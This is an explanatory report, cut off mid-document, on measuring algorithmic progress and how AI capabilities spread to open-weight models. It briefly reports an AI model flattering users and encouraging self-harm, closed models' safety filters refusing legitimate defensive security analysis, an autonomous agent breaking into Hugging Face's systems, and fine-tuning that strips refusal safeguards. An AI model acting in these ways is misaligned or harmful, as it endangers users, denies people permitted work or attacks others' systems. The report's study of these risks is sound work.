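# Tracking the Origin and Spread of Algorithmic Advances in Open-Weight AI Models

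## What is being tracked and why downloadable weights matter

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner. The strongest models have usually been closed, with open-weight models some months behind. The research group Epoch AI measures AI trends, and its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the recent delay at about four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking. Open-weight developers can follow this closely partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and these methods rarely stay inside one company. Tracking these methods helps a government roughly estimate how long it has before an ability that one company controls today is out of anyone's control.

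### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are called weights, or parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts something, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights file and a fairly short program to run it has the model, and doesn't need to pay to train it again.

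Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A small academic experiment may use 10^17 FLOP and a large commercial run more than 10^25. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

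Most of that compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first pass over an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or working code. They may also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is also part of post-training, so what it teaches is stored in the same weights as everything else.

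Developers share models to different degrees. Some offer a model only inside an app, while others let customers send it requests from their own software or even adjust it on the company's servers. All of these models are closed, because the weights never leave the developer's control. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, meaning the weights are public but the training data and training code are not. A fully open model also comes with its data and code, and has no restrictions on use. People often call all downloadable models "open source", but most of them are not. The difference matters for tracking because data and code show outsiders how a developer built a model. With only the weights, they have to work it out from technical papers and experiments.

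The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. It excludes models that companies keep to themselves.

### Algorithmic advances and how to size them

An algorithmic advance is a change in architecture, optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights after each training step), training recipe or data preparation that yields more capability from the same compute. Algorithmic progress is the combined effect of such advances over time. Researchers compare advances as different as a new optimiser and a better-filtered dataset by converting them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If an old recipe needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 1 × 10^24, the gain is 3x.

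In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure the gain from an improvement in terms of training compute. They add the improvement to a model trained with compute C, note the new, higher score, and estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to reach it. The gain is C′/C. They warn that the gain on one benchmark may not apply to others. A model that learns to use a calculator may show a large gain on arithmetic and none on anything else, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean the improvement is worth five times the training compute overall.

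A single number also assumes that an advance helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop that assumption and write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f is constant, it equals the number Davidson and colleagues would find. If f changes with C, the advance is scale-dependent, and a gain quoted without its compute level is incomplete. Two careful teams can then report different gains for the same advance at the same C, because one may report f(C) while the other reports C′/C, which equals f(C′), where C′ is the larger budget the old algorithm needs to match the new one at C. Scale dependence also affects who benefits. An idea that saves little compute at 10^20 FLOP and a great deal at 10^25 is worth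 most to companies that can afford the larger run, even if the idea is widely known.

Most published estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data. Anson Ho, in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, calls the term "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer and prefers "software progress", because he suspects that most of the measured improvement comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written material aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation can also make reductions in training compute look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Ho is unsure whether data can explain so much of the improvement, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very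 fast progress.

The wording matters because ideas and data spread differently. Anyone can copy an idea out of a paper, but a developer who wants a cleaned dataset, or a few million answers from a stronger model, has to produce it or get it from someone else.

### Techniques, capabilities and weights spread separately

When the inventors of a technique publish it, any competent team in the world can read about it the same day. If they keep it secret, other teams may have to rediscover it, infer it from hints or hire someone who knows it.

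A capability spreads more slowly when someone has to pay to reproduce it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper hardware. More developers can therefore afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders achieve better performance than before, which they call the performance effect. A capability can therefore reach many new developers while the leaders stay just as far ahead.

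A company can keep a model's weights private for years, but once it publishes them, they can spread widely within hours, and anyone with a copy can use the model without paying to train it. Someone who stole the weights would also avoid that cost, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

DeepSeek's R1 shows why it helps to distinguish the three. The Chinese company released R1 in January 2025, with performance comparable to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks. DeepSeek had reproduced much of o1's capability without o1's weights ever leaving OpenAI. It then published R1's weights, which let others use that capability without reproducing it themselves.

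Published weights also keep benefiting from techniques that people discover later. Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements that developers can add to a finished model, such as tool use, better prompting and software that lets a model act as an agent. Most improved results on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The figures are rough because the team relied on other people's published results and ran no experiments of its own. Still, they show clearly enough that a model's score on the day of release is closer to the minimum it can achieve than the maximum.

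### What changes when the weights are public

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed GPT-4o model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Governments face the same limit. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after reports of a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking (Fortune, 2026), but such an order cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

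The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what people do with it. The provider of a closed model can log requests, filter them, and ban customers who seem to be planning an attack. These controls don't work when the model runs on someone else's machine.

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can train away its refusals with a modest set of examples. Refusal training is therefore the easiest protection to overestimate, because it looks permanent. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A determined user with enough further training can also undo any of the tamper-resistant safeguards that researchers are developing.

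Some of the differences between open and closed models are a matter of degree. Users trick closed models into harmful answers too. Websites that host weights can take a dangerous model down, which stops many casual users, though it may not stop a motivated one. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in 2024 that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where they can be subject to legal takedown requests. The loss of recall is a difference in kind, because a developer who can patch a weak safeguard on a closed model can never be sure of patching every copy of an open one.

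### What people gain from open weights

Users often want this lack of outside control. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials to an outside provider. A hospital or bank with confidential records has a similar reason to run a model in-house.

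Cost is the other obvious attraction. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* gives the example of Revolut, a European online bank that says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones. The UK's AI Security Institute also found open-weight models much cheaper in its own tests, by an amount that varied widely from model to model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, though it got less far. (Attackers pay the same low prices, of course.)

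Downloadable weights also let people adapt a model for uses its developer did not plan for, such as working in a minority language or taking medical notes. No provider can alter the adapted model or switch it off. Outsiders can also study the model itself. The release of R1 gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier model to examine, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on access to weights.

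More than 270 companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that wide scrutiny finds flaws sooner. Anthropic, which sells closed models, does not want a ban on open weights, but it wants safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It worries that defence may not keep up in every field. A software company can patch a flaw in days, while a vaccine against an engineered virus takes far longer to develop and distribute. Whether defence can keep up probably differs by capability and depends heavily on how much warning defenders get.

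### The tracker's tasks

In 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the US government to monitor how long capabilities take to pass from leading closed models to open ones, and to keep enough in-house expertise to judge the evidence. This involves seven tasks done in sequence, and an error in an early task carries through to the end.

1. Measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of capability is falling.
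2. Attribute that fall to particular advances, and separate new methods from better data and from sheer scale.
3. Trace each important advance back to its first known use and forward into open-weight models, including how their developers obtained it.
4. Date its arrival by the day people could download the weights. Developers sometimes announce a model earlier: in July 2026 AISI was still waiting for the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model already announced, before it could test them.
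5. Compare the best open-weight models with the frontier under the same test conditions, both in general and on the capabilities that could do serious harm.
6. Forecast when open-weight models will reach a capability that only closed models have now, with a range of dates and a probability for each.
7. Update the forecast and the estimate of risk whenever a new model, test result or leak of a method changes the evidence.

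## Estimating the overall rate of algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from existing models, using each model's capabilities, release date and training compute. Measuring it directly would mean training a model with 2020 methods and today's budget, which no developer has a reason to do. The estimates are therefore observational and depend on which models developers happened to build. Most estimates show the compute needed for a given capability falling several-fold each year, but the exact rate varies widely between them. In his 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho makes a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x.

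### Fixing a capability level

The simpler of the two main procedures holds capability constant and follows the compute.

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it that some early model reached.
2. List the later models that reached at least that score, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Keep only the record-setters, meaning those that used less compute than any model before them.
4. Plot their compute against date on a logarithmic scale and fit a line. Its slope is the yearly fall.

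Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked how much compute it took to train image-recognition networks to the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the images in a standard test called ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown retrained newer designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that score. By 2019, a design called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. The required compute had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year.

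The 44x gain depends partly on small choices about training. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its training data but had nearly reached its final score after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x, which lowers the average yearly gain over seven years only from 1.7x to 1.6x. Adjusting how quickly the newer networks' learning rate fell during training often raised their measured efficiency by 2x to 4x, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy.

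The choice of target score matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that old methods can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, which makes new methods look unimportant. Old methods may not reach a hard score with any realistic amount of compute, and then new methods seem to explain almost all of the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the pace of progress could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

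Language models show the same sensitivity. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried the procedure with three older models as targets. The compute needed to match the target's performance halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. They kept this as a rough check and based their main result on a statistical model.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied the procedure to models released from 2023 to 2025. It used an average of ten benchmarks and fitted a line at each of twelve score levels. The median line fell 16x a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell 57x a year. Individual lines ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, though the 2x line was fitted to only two models, released five weeks apart.

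Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the result depended on two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the method was unreliable but agreed that 3x a year was too low for what Scher was measuring.

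Scher measured what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much further the leaders can go with the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on a leader's outputs. It is also the more useful rate for tracking open-weight models, since their developers are usually followers.

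### Fitting a statistical model

The other procedure uses all the models, including those that set no record. Researchers fit a formula linking performance to compute, data and date, and the date term is their estimate of algorithmic progress. As Anson Ho noted in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), this in effect averages over many target scores, but it needs far more data and assumes that the formula is right.

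Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a model to about a hundred image classifiers and found that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months. The 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

For language, Ho and colleagues gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow, and added the date. With simplified symbols, their equation is:

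L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The team set it to zero in most versions because their data could not pin it down.
- A / N^α is the error due to the model's limited size. N is the number of parameters, and α sets how fast the error shrinks as N grows.
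- B / D^β is the error due to limited training data. D is the amount of data, and β does the same job as α.
- The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. With N and D unchanged, the first error shrinks at rate a per year and the second at rate b.

Readers can calculate the headline rate by hand from the fitted values. A year of progress shrinks the size error as much as multiplying N by e^(a/α) would, so a/α is the yearly growth rate of effective parameters. Likewise, b/β is the growth rate of effective data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The fitted values were a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, which give 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year. Since e^0.96 is 2.6, required compute falls by a factor of 2.6 each year, or by half every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues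 refitted the model many times on resampled data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own, and when a refit raises one, it lowers the other. Only the combined rate is stable, so the estimates of 0.06 and 0.90 don't show that nearly all the progress came from better use of data.

The paper's two versions also give different estimates. The 8.4 months (2.7x a year) comes from the March 2024 preprint. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months (3.9x a year) for the same preferred model and 7.5 months (3.0x a year) when they pool different forms of the equation. People usually quote the result as "about eight months" or "3x a year", which is fair as long as they don't treat it as precise.

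### The 22,000-fold figure

The most quoted result from Ho and colleagues' paper is that better pretraining methods were worth 22,000 times more compute. The dataset runs from 2012 to 2023, but this figure covers only the period from 2014. According to a footnote, that is the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. A halving time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings over those nine years, or about 22,000x. The preprint's preferred halving time of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400x over the same period. An eight-month halving time over the dataset's full eleven years would give 16.5 halvings, or about 93,000x.

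Later papers have been imprecise about the period this estimate covers. Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000x as covering ten years, which lowers the yearly rate from 3.0x to 2.7x. That error is small, but converting a yearly rate to a total compounds any error, so the halving time and its interval are safer to reuse.

The 22,000x is also an extrapolation. The largest gain Ho and colleagues saw between actual models in their data was less than half that, and they warn that they have not shown that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one. Over the same nine years, the physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold, so scale contributed more than methods.

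### A worked example

Comparing two OpenAI models is enough for a rough estimate. GPT-3 is a closed model announced in May 2020, and gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight model released in August 2025.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b used about the same amount of training compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (N) and trained on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text (D), so 6 × N × D gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For the newer model, the technical summary *gpt-oss-20b* reports about 210,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that, which gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that only 3.6 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token, so this much compute would cover about 14 trillion tokens. That is consistent with the technical summary, which gives the number of tokens only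 as "trillions".

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% and gpt-oss-20b about 85%. GPT-4 offers a way to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach 85%. It scored 86% in 2023 and used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, about 65 times as much as GPT-3. A factor of 65 over the 5.2 years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b works out to 2.2x a year.

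That is probably too low, because GPT-4 already had better methods than GPT-3. In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates 2x to 5x a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores across OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Over 5.2 years, that range compounds to a total gain of about 40x to 4,000x. The comparison with gpt-oss-20b also leaves out compute spent at the time of use. The model can reason at length before it answers, which accounts for some of its advantage.

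Estimates based on money also need a correction for savings that don't reduce the number of operations used in training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, a 2019 model that cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. This is a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes guesses that it splits into 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from software that uses the chips more fully, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they would account for a 40-fold reduction, or 1.7x a year, compared with 2.5x a year for the total drop in cost.

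### The current range

| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models from 2012 | 2.5x | 1.4x–8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.4x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3.9x | 2.1x–12x (90%) |
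| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) | 2x–200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) |

The newer estimates are higher, but this does not prove that progress sped up, because they cover different models and use benchmarks that also reflect some of the gains from post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a middle estimate of about 6x a year. They placed 179 models on a capability index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability increases with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They attributed the improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms and data. The result depends heavily on the estimated relationship between compute and capability. The Llama 2 models alone imply 4x a year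 and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply 20x, a difference the researchers could not explain. Across the three generations, the full range was 1x to 50x.

Including their error bars, the pretraining estimates in Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His own estimate of 10x is a judgement that also tries to account for post-training, and he suggests it could easily change from day to day. He argues for "several times a year" because results from quite different methods are all consistent with it and individual comparisons like the one above support it.

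Papers from later in 2026 mostly reuse these numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) cites the 6x figure. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four earlier estimates, including the nine-month figure for vision and the 8.4-month figure for language, and gives a range that starts at 1.9x. None of them gives a strong reason to move away from 10x with a range of 2x to 50x. That estimate is a reasonable starting point, as long as any calculation uses the whole range.

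The range matters a great deal for policy. If a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, a developer could reach it with 10^24 FLOP in 3.3 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 2x a year, in one year at 10x, and in about seven months at 50x. As *The Closing Window* points out, a government that monitors only training runs above some compute threshold would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually the relevant runs could fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

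### How far each weakness shifts the result

**Undisclosed compute.** Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so researchers must estimate it or leave the model out. Wrong estimates matter more in shorter series. If the last model's compute is wrong by a factor of 3, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of 1.7 over two years but only 1.13 over nine. Omitting a model can distort the rate as much. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first, but Scher had no good compute figure for it. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, his line for that level is too steep.

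Estimates based on only a handful of models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around five times less compute. A fivefold gain every month would amount to more than 200 million-fold a year. Such outliers affect the median of many lines much less than the average. Scher's median is 16x, while the average is 57x.

**Saturated benchmarks.** Once models score near the maximum, a test can't distinguish a good model from a better one, so few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. Combining several tests lengthens the series but adds assumptions. Developers also tune models to popular benchmarks, which inflates the apparent rate of progress. Anson Ho thinks this calls for only a slightly lower estimate, since models also improve at other things. Some differences in how people run the tests matter more than others. When Ho and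 colleagues allowed for differences in how models split text into tokens, their estimated halving time fell only from 8.4 to 8.0 months. Growth in the amount of text that models can take in at once was potentially more serious. They roughly calculated that it could have lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

**Missing post-training compute** can bias an estimate in either direction. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, so their rate misses improvements such as the training of reasoning models, which Anson Ho, in a survey for Epoch AI, estimates gave roughly a 10x gain on some science and maths tests. An estimate that includes the higher scores but not the compute behind them overstates progress. If half of a new model's compute went into post-training and nobody counted it, the measured gain is twice the real one. There is too little public data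 on post-training compute to correct for this.

**Differences between developers.** *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) makes the most damaging objection. The equation Ho and colleagues used assumes that everyone training a model on the same date has equally good methods, which is plainly false. Random differences would mostly add noise, but the quality of a company's methods is probably correlated with scale, because companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests.

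If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of their skill to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because their methods are better, the fit overestimates it. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and developer quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

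He also has some evidence about the direction. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data, β is about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Their rate of progress in data use is b/β, so the experimental value would make it about nine times slower. If the exponential growth rate for the whole estimate were also cut ninefold, the halving time would grow from 8.4 months to more than six years, and progress would slow from 2.7x a year to 1.1x.

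Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had suggested one such reason, that most of their models were of a size at which a high β is hard to distinguish from a low one in their data. Still, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho, Denain and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute only among models with the same recipe, but they had just three families of four models each.

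**Gains that grow with scale.** Both procedures count any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. The method fails when the benefit of an advance depends on scale. Byrnes imagines that developers switch to a better architecture in 2018, invent nothing afterwards and train bigger models until 2025. If the architecture's advantage is ten times larger at the 2025 scale, the method would record a further 10x of algorithmic progress over those seven years. The error is hard to detect from published models because compute and date rose together, so researchers need experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

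## Measuring what a single advance contributes

To find out how much a single advance contributed, researchers train models themselves, changing only one component. An experiment that removes a component or restores an older version of it is called an ablation. Most single advances tested this way so far have improved models less than doubling the compute would. A few help far more, mainly in large training runs. Better data may have contributed more than better model designs.

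### Running the comparison

A full comparison has six steps.

1. Choose a baseline, meaning a complete training recipe that was good for its time, and fix the training data and test data.
2. Change one component.
3. Tune the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for the old and new versions. If possible, also tune the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between adjustments.
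4. Train both versions at several compute levels. At each level, try different splits between model size and amount of data, and keep the best result.
5. Fit a curve of loss against compute for each version.
6. Pick a point on the old version's curve and find how much compute the new version needs for the same loss. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain at that point. Repeating this along the curve gives f(C).

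*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol like this for testing model architectures. It uses five compute levels from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Researchers with little compute can reuse the baseline's settings and train one model per level, while those with more can retune everything. The next step is to train 1-billion-parameter models on about 160 billion tokens to see whether the gain holds in a longer run.

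Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in compute. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) tests a new way of carrying information between a model's layers. The method lowered loss by 2.7% at the largest size tested. Averaged over four model sizes, the ordinary design needed 1.58 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make a new method appear to bring a large gain when it brings none. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested claims that new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the usual choice. Several of these claims relied on comparisons with AdamW using settings copied from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. When they tuned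 AdamW and ten rivals with equal care, no rival was more than 1.4 times faster. They also found that the ranking could flip late in training, as the learning rate fell, so comparisons made partway through a run can mislead.

Comparing optimisers at one batch size can mislead, even when each is carefully tuned. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimisers at every batch size they tested. One of them, SOAP, was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch but fell to third at 2 million. A developer who trains with large batches could easily pick the wrong optimiser from a small-batch test.

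### Most components are worth less than 2x

Gundlach and colleagues ran the broadest set of ablations, testing changes that developers adopted over the past decade. Their baseline was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. For each change, they tried at least three learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

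| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Replacing the older SGD optimiser with AdamW | 1.67x |
| Encoding word positions as rotations (rotary encoding) instead of adding fixed wave patterns | 1.44x |
| Replacing the GeLU activation function with SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Using a simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
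| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | Under 1.05x |

Multiplying gains like these overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before Transformers. Multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. When they undid four later improvements to the Transformer together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with a predicted 3.55.

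Removing one component from a modern recipe can make that component look more valuable than it was when developers first added it, because the remaining parts may not work well without it. Similarly, a modern car with a Model T engine would run worse than the original Model T, because the car's other parts don't suit that engine.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7x for the same comparison, much closer to the predicted 3.55x. For the LSTM comparison, individual runs gave 5.9x, which is even further below the prediction than 7.9x.

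Recent architecture papers mostly report gains of a similar size. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) reports a gain of 1.30x from another change to the connections between layers, based on models with 70 million to 626 million parameters. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports 1.74x for a larger redesign, compared with the public OLMo-3 architecture. This result is easier to trust because its developers searched for good settings at every compute level. Both figures also come from developers measuring their own designs, so they are more likely to be too high than too low.

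### Gains that grow with scale

At small scale, then, the known improvements don't come close to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100x, even after adding estimates from other papers for the changes they hadn't tested. They suspected that scale-dependent advances explained the gap, so they trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model and fitted these curves:

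- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute could remove. The exponents matter most, and the Transformer has the larger one, so its loss falls faster as compute grows.

According to the two equations, an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP reaches a loss 2.88 above the floor. A Transformer reaches the same loss with about 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so the gain, f(10^17), is about 14. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain is about 7. In general, f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

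Undoing the later improvements to the Transformer barely changed its scaling exponent, from 0.093 to 0.089. Switching its optimiser from AdamW to SGD also made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that these improvements give roughly constant gains across scales.

Gundlach and colleagues identified a second advance whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow together. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs but more and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the gain from the newer approach and ran no experiment. They assumed that developers had followed the older advice, which is unclear for many models.

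They then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | Extrapolation from small models |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | Calculation from published scaling laws |
| Everything else | 2.6x | Small ablations and other papers |
| All together | About 3,360x | Product of the three |

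The switch to Transformers and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide gains that multiply. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could explain this gap.

Because the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, the total also depends on which model's compute budget is held fixed. On the fitted curves above, an LSTM trained on 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would match a Transformer trained with about 360 times less compute. If the Transformer's budget is fixed at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times more compute to match it. Gundlach and colleagues define f(C) the first way, with the LSTM's budget fixed, but their totals for 2023 fit the second. For the early Transformer with rebalancing,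 their fitted curves give about 230x the first way and 1,400x the second, and they report 1,309x.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

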